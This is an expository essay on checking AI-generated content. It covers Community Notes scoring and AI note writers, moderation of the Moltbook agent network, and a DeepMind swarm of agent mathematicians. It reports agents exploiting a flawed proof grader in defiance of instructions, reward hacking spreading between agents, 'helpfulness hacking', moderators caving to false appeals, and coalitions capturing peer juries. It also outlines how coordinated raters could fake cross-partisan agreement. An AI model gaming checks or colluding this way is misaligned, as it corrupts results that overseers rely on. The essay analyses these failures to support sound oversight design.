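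Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, no rater is unusually lenient, and each note gets equal numbers of ratings from people with viewpoints of −1 (left) and +1 (right). One note correctly says that somebody edited a clip of a right-wing politician to make the speech sound worse. Another correctly says that a viral photo of a flood is ten years old. A third makes the same claim about a different flood photo, but that photo is new, and the note links to an old picture that looks similar.

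| Note | Average rating, left | Average rating, right | Helpfulness | Viewpoint | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited clip (true) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.20 | +0.40 | No |
| Old flood photo (true) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.55 | −0.05 | Yes |
| New flood photo (false) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.55 | −0.05 | Yes |

The right rated the clip note 0.8 higher than the left did. Only the last term can explain this gap, because it raises the prediction for one side and lowers it for the other, while a note's helpfulness adds the same amount to everyone's predicted rating. The right's prediction is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.9, and the left's is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1.

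The score separates the clip note from the flood notes but not the flood notes from each other, because raters gave them identical ratings and the formula has no other input. The false note would fail only if enough raters opened the link and compared the pictures.

If only right-leaning people had rated the clip note, helpfulness and viewpoint could explain their high ratings equally well. The program divides the ratings between the two by penalizing large values, five times as heavily for helpfulness as for viewpoint. If many ratings averaged 0.9, which is 0.6 above the overall mean, about 0.5 of that difference would be attributed to viewpoint and only 0.1 to helpfulness. Another "helpful" rating from the side that already likes a note can even lower the note's score.

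The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it works like adding about nine imaginary ratings with zero helpfulness. Each flood note would therefore need 24 real ratings to reach the threshold, since 0.55 × 24 / (24 + 9) = 0.40. Waiting for more ratings protects X against flukes, but it delays the true note and the false one equally. Since late 2025, X has also used a second scoring model, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has evaluated them.

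Notes on election rumours, like the clip note, often fail to pass. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes a claim that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The evidence was a screenshot of the Associated Press website taken while it was updating its totals. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement officials all disputed the claim, and both people and AI systems wrote notes about it, but none passed. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) examined 1.9 million notes with 135 million ratings and compared them with data on politics in 13 countries. They attribute this undermoderation to the algorithm's design, not to a lack of notes.

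### AI writers since 2025

X admitted the first AI note writer on 2 September 2025. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), Miller, Baxter and colleagues describe the rules for AI writers, which they helped design as members of the Community Notes team. Anyone can build a writer, but it can respond only to posts that users have flagged or questioned. X labels its notes as AI-generated and scores them with the same algorithm it uses for human-written notes.

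A new writer has to pass three tests on its 50 most recent notes before contributors see any of them. At least 95% must have links that load, and at least 98% must be free of abuse. A classifier also predicts whether raters will think the notes address the post's claims without giving opinions. None of these tests checks whether the linked page supports the note, so the false flood note would pass them.

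The number of notes the writer can then publish each day depends mainly on its hit rate. This is the number of its recent notes that raters found helpful, minus the number they found unhelpful, divided by the total number of its recent notes. A false note counts as a hit if raters find it helpful. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can publish 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can publish 500.

The number of AI notes grew slowly at first. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes in the seven months to March 2026. By June, X's own system, the Community Writer, was writing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed. DiResta (2026) reports in *Briefing* that in September the Community Writer's six accounts wrote more than 90% of AI notes and 55% of all notes with helpful status. It had not been clear before that X operated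 these accounts. X now shows 86% more notes a day than just before AI writers arrived.

AI notes have become less likely to reach helpful status as their number has grown. R Street found that 18.0% of them reached it in the early months, compared with 8.9% of human notes. By September 2026, the rate for X's accounts was about 9%, counting notes they had deleted. The rate may have fallen partly because AI notes were covering posts that fewer users had flagged.

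### Writing what raters will like

Before the first AI writer started, three members of X's team had worked with university researchers on a plan for using them. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Li, De and colleagues proposed that people and language models should write notes but only people should rate them. They also suggested training models on the results. A reward model would predict how different kinds of people would rate a draft, estimate its helpfulness score from those predictions, and use that score as the reward.

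They warned that this could lead to "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write polished, apparently neutral notes that persuade raters without being accurate. More capable models could also assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim, making errors harder for raters to spot. Wen and colleagues had already produced a similar result by training a chatbot on human approval.

Li and colleagues proposed several safeguards:

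- AI assistants could help raters check a note, for instance by having one model attack it and another defend it.
- X could adjust the scoring so that the polish of AI writing doesn't count for too much.
- Platforms could verify that each rater is a separate person and limit any one account's influence.
- A screening program could group near-identical notes, so that raters don't waste time on them.

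A debate between models would help most with notes like the false flood note, because the attacking model could show that the two pictures differ. It would help less if both models relied on the same mistaken source. X scores AI notes with the same algorithm it uses for everyone else's.

X has adopted the idea of training on raters' judgements. The Community Writer includes a version of Grok, X's language model, further trained on Community Notes data, and another customised model that predicts whether raters will find a draft helpful. In June 2026 the system produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000, of which about 3,600 reached helpful status. Another program monitors the ratings of submitted notes and deletes those that look unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves raters' time but would also tend to remove true notes that one side dislikes.

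The system does check accuracy in some ways. Its models search the web and can decline to write a note if they find no good source. For posts with pictures or video, a filter compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. If a note claims that a picture is old, the source must contain exactly the same picture, so this filter should catch the false flood note. But the filter is part of X's own AI writer, and other AI writers don't have to use it.

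Miller and colleagues evaluate the Community Writer by its speed, the views its notes receive and how often raters approve of them. They don't report how many of its notes are true, so their results can't show whether training and filtering have made the notes more accurate or only more agreeable to raters.

### Comparing notes with expert judgements

X's main defence is that contributors still decide which notes to show, even though AI has changed how people get them. Contributors rejected or ignored about nine in ten of the Community Writer's notes, so they are not simply approving whatever it produces. X also publishes its algorithm and the ratings, so outsiders can examine its decisions.

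Evidence also links agreement across viewpoints to accuracy. In a 2021 experiment by Jennifer Allen and colleagues, three professional fact-checkers researched 207 news articles, and 1,128 Americans rated the articles from only the headline and opening sentence. The average ratings of small, politically balanced groups agreed with the fact-checkers' ratings about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Laprevotte also cites research in which fact-checkers and Birdwatch notes agreed far more often than they disagreed.

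Balanced groups do well partly because left-wing and right-wing errors tend to cancel out. Errors that both sides share remain, as they do with panels of AI reviewers. For example, neither side has a political reason to doubt a false claim about a flood photo. People in the 2021 experiment also rated accuracy, whereas contributors on X rate helpfulness, which includes tone, clarity and whether the post needed a note.

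Agreement between notes and fact-checkers is not entirely independent evidence either, because some contributors are evidently repeating what professionals have already established. Miller and colleagues cite a finding that notes on previously documented falsehoods were twice as likely to cite fact-checking sources as other sources. Relying on fact-checkers is a sensible way to write an accurate note, but the resulting agreement gives less reason to expect accuracy on claims that no professional has examined.

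The best-known figure on accuracy comes from a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, in which Matthew Allen and colleagues judged 97% of the notes they examined about COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate. This is reassuring about those notes, though vaccines are a subject with plenty of authoritative sources. As with LLM judges tested on ordinary answers, the figure doesn't show how well the raters catch errors, since most of the notes they rejected may have been accurate too.

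The *JAMA* study also predates AI-written notes. Its notes came from people who had not trained on how thousands of earlier notes scored, so its 97% figure may not apply to the notes X shows now.

### AI notes compared with human notes

Li and Bakker, who also worked on the 2025 plan, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. The researchers analysed 108,169 ratings of these notes from 42,521 contributors.

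X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. But the comparison was unfair to the AI writer, which had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. On posts with both kinds of note, about two-thirds of the human notes came first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes, and the algorithm favours notes with more ratings.

Individual ratings, however, favored the AI notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, and left-leaning raters did much the same. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Li and Bakker also recalculated the helpfulness scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a statistically significant difference. In the optional tags that accompany ratings, contributors tended to describe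 the AI notes as less biased and better sourced.

R Street found a similar advantage among notes that had received enough ratings for a verdict. Raters found 88.8% of those AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5% of the human ones. Their most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need a note.

Both studies show that people like AI notes, but neither measured accuracy. Good sources and neutral language are reasonable grounds for liking a note. However, a model that games helpfulness ratings would also learn to use neutral wording and respectable-looking links, so raters' tags can't rule out the problem the designers feared.

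### The shortage of ratings

Language models can write notes far faster than volunteers can rate them. DiResta reports that 88% of notes remain in the category "Needs More Ratings", a share that has barely changed in three years. In June 2026 more than half of the notes in that category had fewer than ten ratings, effectively the minimum for a note to be shown. According to Laprevotte, a note appears on average 26 hours after the post, by which time most people who will see the post have already seen it.

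AI writers use the limited supply of ratings more efficiently. In R Street's data, contributors gave 304 ratings for every AI note that succeeded and 908 for every human note that did. In June the Community Writer supplied 41% of notes but used 22% of ratings, so its notes received on average about 40% as many ratings as other writers' notes.

An operator who minimises the ratings used for each successful note also reduces the chance that someone will notice a mistake in it. If one rater in twenty would check a source and find that it doesn't support the note, ten independent raters would all miss the error 60% of the time, while a hundred would all miss it less than 1% of the time.

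In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it in response. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, analysed all 19,146 versions produced by early May. Revision generally raised the helpfulness scores, and suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim were among the most effective. But only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. Half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer, and only about 41% of those who rated a first version also rated the second.

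Laprevotte proposes a rule for publishing notes on less evidence. X would show a note if its ratings were at least as strong in every measured respect as those of several notes it had already shown, with extra safeguards against opposition. Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 past notes. It recovered about three-quarters of those that X had shown and added 35,945 others. A balanced sample of raters found the additions about as helpful as the notes that only X's method had selected. The rule would make better use of scarce ratings, but if raters had approved agreeable falsehoods in the past, those notes would serve as precedents for showing new ones.

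### Coordinated raters

Raters can also agree in advance how to rate a note instead of giving their honest opinions. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a note correcting a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, which gained helpful status in about three hours. Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, then asked its subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful. About a day later, the note had lost its helpful status. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers were responsible, since notes can lose support for other reasons, but reporters found at least twenty similar appeals from this channel and another.

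Simulations suggest that such campaigns can work. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) modelled contributors with known biases and intentions. Coordinated raters, who according to Laprevotte made up 5% to 20% of all raters in the simulations, could completely suppress the helpful notes they targeted while leaving other notes largely unaffected. An operator who monitored only the overall number of notes shown could easily miss the attack.

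Promoting a false note is harder, because the attackers need support from both sides. They could divide their accounts into two groups and have one rate notes for a while as a typical left-wing contributor would, and the other as a typical right-wing contributor would. The program would then assign the groups opposite viewpoints, and when both rated the false note as helpful, their ratings would look like agreement across the political divide. Faking this agreement takes more knowledge of the platform than buying fake votes, but it doesn't require a software fault. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) analyses how well the main scoring model resists manipulation. X has added defences to that model against organised rating.

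AI agents could run the accounts for such an attack, since imitating a partisan's ratings is much easier than writing a convincing note. X's entry requirements slow this down. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), contributors need a verified phone number, a clean record and at least six months of activity on X. Many real subscribers to a Telegram channel would already meet these requirements.

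## Moderating a social network of AI agents by content and by questioning

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026 as a social network for AI agents. Like Reddit, it has topic communities where agents post, reply in threads and vote. The rules let people read but not take part. Most agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act on its owner's behalf. The owner writes the files that set the agent's personality and aims. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues explain in *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) that Moltbook schedules a visit from each agent about every four hours and ranks content by karma, the points it earns from votes.

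Karma measures popularity, and an owner with enough accounts could fake it, voting a false post to the top without persuading anyone. Security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, and one researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts.

Moltbook was lightly moderated. In February 2026 it introduced a puzzle meant to keep people from posting, but 10a Labs point out in *When Agents Talk* (2026) that a person can have a language model solve it. They also had a language model classify 228,684 posts from the site's first 17 days. The model marked 12.9% as manipulative, 3.7% as toxic and 1.5% as malicious, for example because they tried to steal passwords. When experts reviewed about 400 of the labels, they disagreed most often about manipulative posts, the largest harmful group. Many harmful posts appeared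 in ordinary discussions of trading and agent software, so filtering by topic would not have separated them from harmless posts.

*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which compares Moltbook with Reddit, reports that activity peaked in the second week and then declined. Meta bought the site in March for an undisclosed sum and hired Schlicht and co-founder Ben Parr (*Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook*, Cyprus Mail, 2026). Moltbook is still running. The October 2026 version of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, by De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

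### How many agents were acting on their own

An owner can tell an agent exactly what to post, and an early security flaw let anyone post as any agent. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to detect human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its schedule should post fairly regularly, while a person who steps in will usually disturb the rhythm. For each account, Li calculated

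coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap.

Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours have a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of about 0.18. Gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 15 hours have the same mean but a coefficient of about 1.6. Li classed accounts with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced.

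Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as ambiguous. About 46,000 other accounts had posted too little to classify.

A 44-hour shutdown provided a check on whether irregular timing indicates an attentive owner. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards, so accounts with attentive owners should have returned first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

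However, the shutdown may also have distorted the measure. An agent with 20 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours has a coefficient of about 1.4, so it would count as human-influenced if the calculation included the shutdown. Weidener and colleagues also cite a study that found no reliable four-hour rhythm in Moltbook's posts. The 15.3% figure is therefore a rough estimate. Li found no significant link between an account's timing and signs of human involvement in its text, such as promotional wording, so a moderator reading the posts would probably not have identified human influence any better.

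### Bot-Mod: asking the author

In *Moderation by Interrogation* (2026), Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues present Bot-Mod, a system that judges an agent by its post and then by its answers to as many as three questions. It chooses among five intents:

- organic contribution: taking part with no hidden aim
- subtle promotion: steering readers towards a product while seeming neutral
- narrative pushing: advancing a political or ideological position while sounding even-handed
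- elicitation: getting others to reveal passwords or settings, or to perform actions
- spam: posting irrelevant material while sounding helpful

The researchers created their own agents so that they would know each agent's real intent. GPT-5 wrote hidden instructions suited to particular Moltbook communities, and three small open models (Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B) followed them to write posts and comments. The main test had 1,890 items from seven communities, 822 of them by malicious agents. A second test had 2,196 items from six communities that the researchers had not used to tune the system.

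In Bot-Mod, a moderator model, Qwen3-8B, first reads the post and estimates the probability of each intent. The researchers had to make these estimates much less extreme to match the true intents in the training data. With only two possible intents, their correction would turn 99% confidence into about 64%.

The system then asks how the agent decided where to post, requests specific links and threads that it can check, and asserts that the agent has an outside goal, inviting a correction. It doesn't ask the moderator model whether the answers sound honest. For each intent, it tells the model to assume that goal and measures how likely the model would then be to write the agent's actual answer. It updates the probabilities with

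new probability ∝ old probability × exp(15.4 × (fit − usual fit)).

"Fit" is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, given that goal. "Usual fit" is the average fit of other agents' answers to the same type of question, which corrects for goals that make every answer look likely.

Suppose that, after reading the post, Bot-Mod puts the probability of organic contribution at 70% and of narrative pushing at 30%. If the agent's answer fits the first goal 0.02 better than usual and the second 0.10 better, the odds of narrative pushing rise by a factor of exp(15.4 × 0.08), or about 3.4, which brings its probability to about 60%. Bot-Mod stops when it is 98% sure whether the agent is malicious, or after three questions, and flags the agent if the malicious intents have a combined probability of at least 50%.

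The table compares Bot-Mod with four alternatives. BERT is an older language model that the researchers trained to classify the posts. AgentXposed is an earlier system in which an LLM judge questions an agent and looks for shifts in its apparent personality.

| Method | Malicious caught, familiar communities | Ordinary flagged, familiar communities | Malicious caught, new communities | Ordinary flagged, new communities |
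|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, content only | 49.8% | 5.5% | 53.8% | 9.2% |
| BERT, content only | 54.7% | 9.6% | 41.9% | 8.9% |
| AgentXposed | 47.3% | 23.9% | 47.7% | 25.4% |
| LLM judge with Bot-Mod's questions | 63.9% | 14.0% | 69.9% | 15.4% |
| Bot-Mod | 67.2% | 9.1% | 58.3% | 7.0% |

Bot-Mod caught more malicious agents than the content-only methods, and not only because it flagged agents more readily. When the researchers adjusted its threshold to flag as many ordinary agents as Qwen3-8B did from content alone, it caught 60.1% of malicious agents in familiar communities and 66.4% in new ones. Questioning agents helped about twice as much with comments as with posts, probably because comments are shorter and reveal less.

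Most of the improvement came from questioning the agents, since an LLM judge that read the same answers also caught more malicious agents. In new communities, the judge caught more than Bot-Mod but flagged over twice as many ordinary agents. The likelihood scoring mainly reduced false accusations, and that reduction depended on the moderator model. With Mistral-7B in place of Qwen3-8B, Bot-Mod flagged 34.7% of ordinary agents in familiar communities and 40.2% in new ones.

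Bot-Mod also did best on simulated LinkedIn conversations in which a supposed recruiter, journalist or funding officer tried to extract private information. Its F1 score was 0.867, compared with 0.771 for Qwen3-8B reading the content alone. F1 combines the share of malicious agents caught with the share of accusations that were correct. But all these agents were simulated, and real owners' aims may be less clear. For example, a developer's agent that recommends the developer's free software could fit two of the five intents.

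### Posts that look ordinary

Bot-Mod's most common error was to mistake a malicious agent for an ordinary one, especially when the agent was pushing a narrative or eliciting information. These agents are designed to post on topic.

Suppose an owner tells an agent to turn others against a planned bridge while sounding even-handed. In a community about local transport, the agent correctly posts that a similar bridge cost twice its budget. An agent with no agenda might have posted the same thing. If both kinds of agent are equally likely to write a given post, reading it doesn't change the odds that its author is malicious, by Bayes' rule. If 5% of the community's agents are pushing a narrative, the chance that this author is one of them stays at 5%, and a moderator who removed every such post would punish 19 ordinary agents for each malicious one.

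A more capable model can't overcome this limit, because the information it would need isn't in the text. The same limit applies to any score based on content alone, including an AI reviewer's score for a fabricated paper.

Questions provide new information about the author, though not always enough. Most answers moved Bot-Mod's estimate towards the true intent, but answers from agents eliciting information barely helped in familiar communities and were slightly misleading in new ones.

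An account's history could also help. Suppose 90% of the bridge agent's posts on the subject are unfavourable, compared with 60% of an ordinary agent's. One unfavourable post multiplies the odds of an agenda by only 1.5, but ten in a row multiply them by about 58, which raises a 5% probability to about 75%. This assumes that ordinary agents choose each post independently. An agent that sincerely opposes the bridge would produce the same record, so a consistent position doesn't establish that there is a hidden instruction. Al-Lawati and colleagues leave using an agent's history to future work.

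An agent's intent also doesn't reliably show whether its claims are true. The bridge agent's claim was true despite its hidden aim, and an agent with no hidden aim can repeat a misconception or post a false proof it has mistaken for a valid one.

### Whether AI moderators look for evidence

A moderator can find much of the evidence about a source on the platform itself. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents look for such evidence. Their benchmark, MIRAGE, has 750 tasks in which the visible information often points to the wrong decision. In one task, a user has posted the same software project in three forums, which looks like spam. The user's history shows that the posts were spread over two months, differed in content and suited their forums, so the moderator should approve the latest one.

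The researchers ran eight models on 115 of the tasks, including 30 set on a copy of a Reddit-style site. The table gives the results for those 30 on the runs without hints. The evidence score is the average share of the necessary pages that the model visited. The decision score gives full credit for the best action and 0.8 for an acceptable alternative.

| Model | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
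| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 50.9% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.7% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.1% | 60.0% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 61.6% | 76.7% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 43.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 42.7% | 64.0% |
| Mistral Large | 44.5% | 73.3% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.5% | 44.0% |

The evidence scores are probably too high because the page that opens automatically can count as evidence. An appendix gives lower scores for 25 Reddit tasks, from 22.5% to 46.5%.

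Models often made the right decision without the evidence for it. On tasks that depended on a user's history, the average decision score was 70.8%, but the score for reasoning from the relevant facts was only 5.0%. On tasks that required checking a source, the models visited 75.0% of the necessary pages but scored only 40.4% on decisions. An operator therefore can't judge how well a moderator investigates from its decisions, or the reverse. The models' explanations are also unreliable, since 12.6% of all runs cited invented facts.

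Giving the models hints about where to look raised the average evidence score on the Reddit tasks by 9.0 percentage points and the decision score by 7.9. The hints contained keywords from the correct solution, so ordinary instructions would probably help less.

### False appeals

Sakib and colleagues also tested how moderators respond to appeals on some of the Reddit and online-shopping tasks. After a correct decision, the model received one plausible but false appeal, such as a guilty user's complaint of an unlawful ban. The GPT model reversed 60% of its correct decisions and the Gemini model reversed 52%.

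After a wrong decision, each model received an appeal backed by valid evidence. GPT, Gemini and Qwen-3 32B fully corrected none of their mistakes, and Qwen-3 235B corrected 11.1%. In some cases Qwen-3 32B admitted the error but didn't take the action needed to reverse it.

Part of this asymmetry is expected. A moderator on the Reddit tasks chooses among eight actions, so almost any change to a correct decision makes it worse, while a random change to a wrong decision has only a one-in-seven chance of being right. The cases that models first got wrong may also have been harder. But the valid appeals supplied evidence, so the models should have done much better than chance.

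A claim of innocence is weak evidence, because guilty and innocent users both make it. An operator could require a moderator to find a new, checkable fact, such as the dates of the software developer's earlier posts, before reversing a decision. This rule would stop many false appeals, but it would also fail innocent users whose evidence the moderator can't find.

### Delay, false accusations and load

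As with AI reviewers' flags on research papers, most accusations will be false if malicious agents are rare. Suppose malicious agents write 500 of 10,000 posts (5%). At its rates for new communities, Bot-Mod would flag about 290 of the malicious posts and about 665 of the 9,500 ordinary ones, so about 70% of the flagged posts would be ordinary. In the researchers' own test, only 13% of flagged items were ordinary, because malicious agents wrote 45% of all the items. Using such a flag to delay a post or send it for review would be safer than using it to ban the agent that wrote it.

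Questioning also takes time. The agents in the test answered at once, but a Moltbook agent that reads messages only when it visits every four hours could take half a day to answer three questions asked one at a time. In the meantime, the operator would have to hide the post or let others act on it, and would also need a policy for agents that never reply.

Bot-Mod makes about 18 calls to the moderator model for each item. At the end of January 2026, Moltbook received nearly 43,000 posts a day, so checking every post would have required about nine calls a second. But 10a Labs recorded a spam campaign that reached about 5,000 posts in one minute, and questioning the author of each one would have taken about 90,000 calls.

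When Al-Lawati and colleagues let Bot-Mod stop questioning agents at 85% certainty instead of 98%, the average number of questions in new communities fell from 2.88 to 1.01. Its F1 score for detecting malicious agents stayed at 0.699, but Bot-Mod became worse at identifying their specific aims.

An operator could also question each account once instead of once per post. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments before Moltbook intervened and their share of activity fell to 0.5%. Questioning those four would have taken about 72 calls. An owner could defeat this by spreading the same comments over thousands of accounts, which was easy because Moltbook did not limit registrations.

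## A research swarm whose grader accepted false proofs

In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind described how a platform of AI mathematicians filled with falsehoods, in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. The mathematicians wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This is about the strongest test of truth there is, so the platform should have been much harder to fill with falsehoods than Moltbook, which had no test of whether a post was true.

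Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes an experiment in which a hundred agents running on the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical statements, ranging from simple problems to unsolved conjectures. An automated grader checked each submission, and the platform added every proof it accepted to a shared library that the agents could read. The agents could also post on a public board and send each other private messages. They were told not to cheat and warned that any attempt to get round the grader would earn no credit.

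According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers wanted to see how a large group of agents would collaborate, not test for cheating. But the grader, a lightweight program built around Lean, had a flaw that made it accept some false proofs.

### From 37 problems to 71

The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. An agent called prover-theta then discovered the flaw, and within 27 minutes the grader had marked the other 34 problems as solved. It accepted a proof about every 48 seconds during this period, compared with every 92 seconds before, although the remaining problems were presumably the hardest. An operator watching only the score would have seen it rise from 52% to 100%.

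The false proofs spread mainly through the library. Agents looked there for examples of good technique, and the newest examples were false proofs that the grader had accepted. Some agents worked out how those proofs had got past the grader and saved the method in their notes. Later, agents also shared the method in messages.

Once this had started, honest work was unlikely to earn credit, because only the first agent to solve a problem got credit and the problem then closed for good. If the 34 problems closed at an even pace and in random order, an agent that needed another 20 minutes at 12:15 to finish a genuine proof would have had a 26% chance of finding its problem still open. The warning about cheating also lost credibility. After seeing other agents' false proofs pass without consequences, one agent reasoned that the warning "now appears to be a bluff".

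Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups:

- Exploiters (9%) ignored the rule and used the flaw.
- Converts (5%) hesitated or refused at first, then cheated under competitive pressure.
- Whistleblowers (24%) refused to cheat and raised the alarm.
- Unaware solvers (62%) never noticed the flaw and kept working on genuine proofs.

Apparently, 14 agents were enough to make nearly half of the accepted proofs false. More agents might have cheated if the problems had lasted longer. Of the 38 agents that noticed the flaw, 14 (37%) exploited it. If the rest had also noticed it and exploited it at the same rate, about 37 of the 100 agents would have cheated, though the agents that noticed first may not be typical.

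These percentages describe a single run. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it was probably not a fluke. But all the agents in the run used the same model and competed under the same first-come rule, so the case study can't show how much the model or the rule contributed to the cheating.

### The accepted label as evidence

At 12:15 every proof in the library was genuine, so acceptance was excellent evidence that a proof was correct. Half an hour later only 37 of the 71 accepted proofs were genuine, but all 71 carried the same label. A mathematician who relied on three of them, chosen at random, would have had about a 14% chance of picking only genuine proofs.

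A label can also mislead an agent about what the operator will tolerate. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem where one of the visible tests required a wrong answer. The agent could submit correct code that failed this test, stop and report the fault, or cheat by writing code to fit the wrong answer, which the instructions forbade. In the team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, usually marked accepted if it had passed the visible tests and rejected if it had not. The agents did not compete for a shrinking pool of problems.

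A single accepted cheat in the record raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. False work can therefore spread without DeepMind's first-come rule. But it doesn't spread among all models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

In a starker comparison from Vaid, 94% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, while 4% did after seeing only honest work. Those figures appear to come from teams whose members had written the record themselves. Agents may be more likely to cheat on some problems than on others, and a team working on such a problem would have more cheats in its record and more cheating afterwards. The experiments in which Vaid planted the record avoid this difficulty.

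The starting rate was 44% because agents in that experiment had read a sentence saying, accurately, that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate comparison, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading this sentence, and 4 of 68 cheated without it.

Agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take acceptance as permission, or because the record gives them working code. Vaid found evidence for both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a notice that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the author, so the cheat's status mattered. But in another experiment, removing the labels and keeping the sentence about acceptance reduced copying only from 81 of 84 agents to 74. An AI reviewer then took over the labelling and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the reviewed cheats still cheated. Leaving a rejected false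 item where others can read it may therefore still help it spread, though Vaid did not test whether deleting it would work better.

How far cheating spreads also depends on the task. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, while on another, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to proofs or written work.

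### Whistleblowers who could not correct the record

In DeepMind's swarm, an agent called prover-beta audited the library, found that accepted proofs were false, and messaged three other agents. It filed reports demanding that the organisers disqualify the cheats, and stopped proving theorems in protest. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw with its own test but declined to exploit it. It posted a public warning, filed a bug report and quit. Prover-phi asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. Several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed technical fixes.

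None of this removed a false proof from the library. The reports went to a feedback channel that the researchers read only after the run. The agents had no way to dispute a proof, delete it or penalise its author. MiniMax could rebuild MaxProof's grader when an audit found false proofs with perfect scores, but these agents could only complain. Those that quit or went on strike also left more of the remaining problems to those that cheated.

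The warnings also came late. In one of Vaid's experiments, a teammate posted a message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule against cheating. After this warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed a cheat without a label, but 82% did if the record marked it as accepted. DeepMind's case matches the condition with the accepted cheat, because the whistleblowers learned of the flaw from proofs that the grader had already passed.

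DeepMind's follow-up, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, posted on 4 December 2026, tested what happens when agents can correct false results. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries*, the study used 100 agents, mostly running on newer Gemini models, and the same number of problems, in more than 200 simulations. Without governance tools, 44% to 50% of proofs were false, close to the original run's 48%. With the tools, the agents retracted every false proof and expelled every offender without punishing honest agents, although nobody had specifically told them to monitor each other.

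The weakness was the juries of agents that decided on sanctions, which a dishonest coalition of around half the population could take over and use to expel honest agents. If each jury had five randomly chosen members and decided by majority, a coalition with 14% of the agents, the share that cheated in the first study, would control about 2% of juries. A coalition with 30% would control 16%, and one with half the agents would control half. Each honest agent expelled would also increase the coalition's expected share of the next jury. Independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeover better.

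Enforcement has also worked better than instructions in simulated markets. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) cites an experiment in which enforced rules cut severe collusion among language-model agents from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a written constitution against collusion did not reliably reduce it. This fits the original DeepMind run, in which every agent had read that cheating would earn no credit and 14 cheated anyway.

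### Checking a formal proof more than once

Paglieri and colleagues argue that fixing the grader is not enough, because each repair is met with new exploits and the exploiters have the advantage in speed and persistence. That may well be true of graders in general, but formal mathematics allows much better checking than the swarm had.

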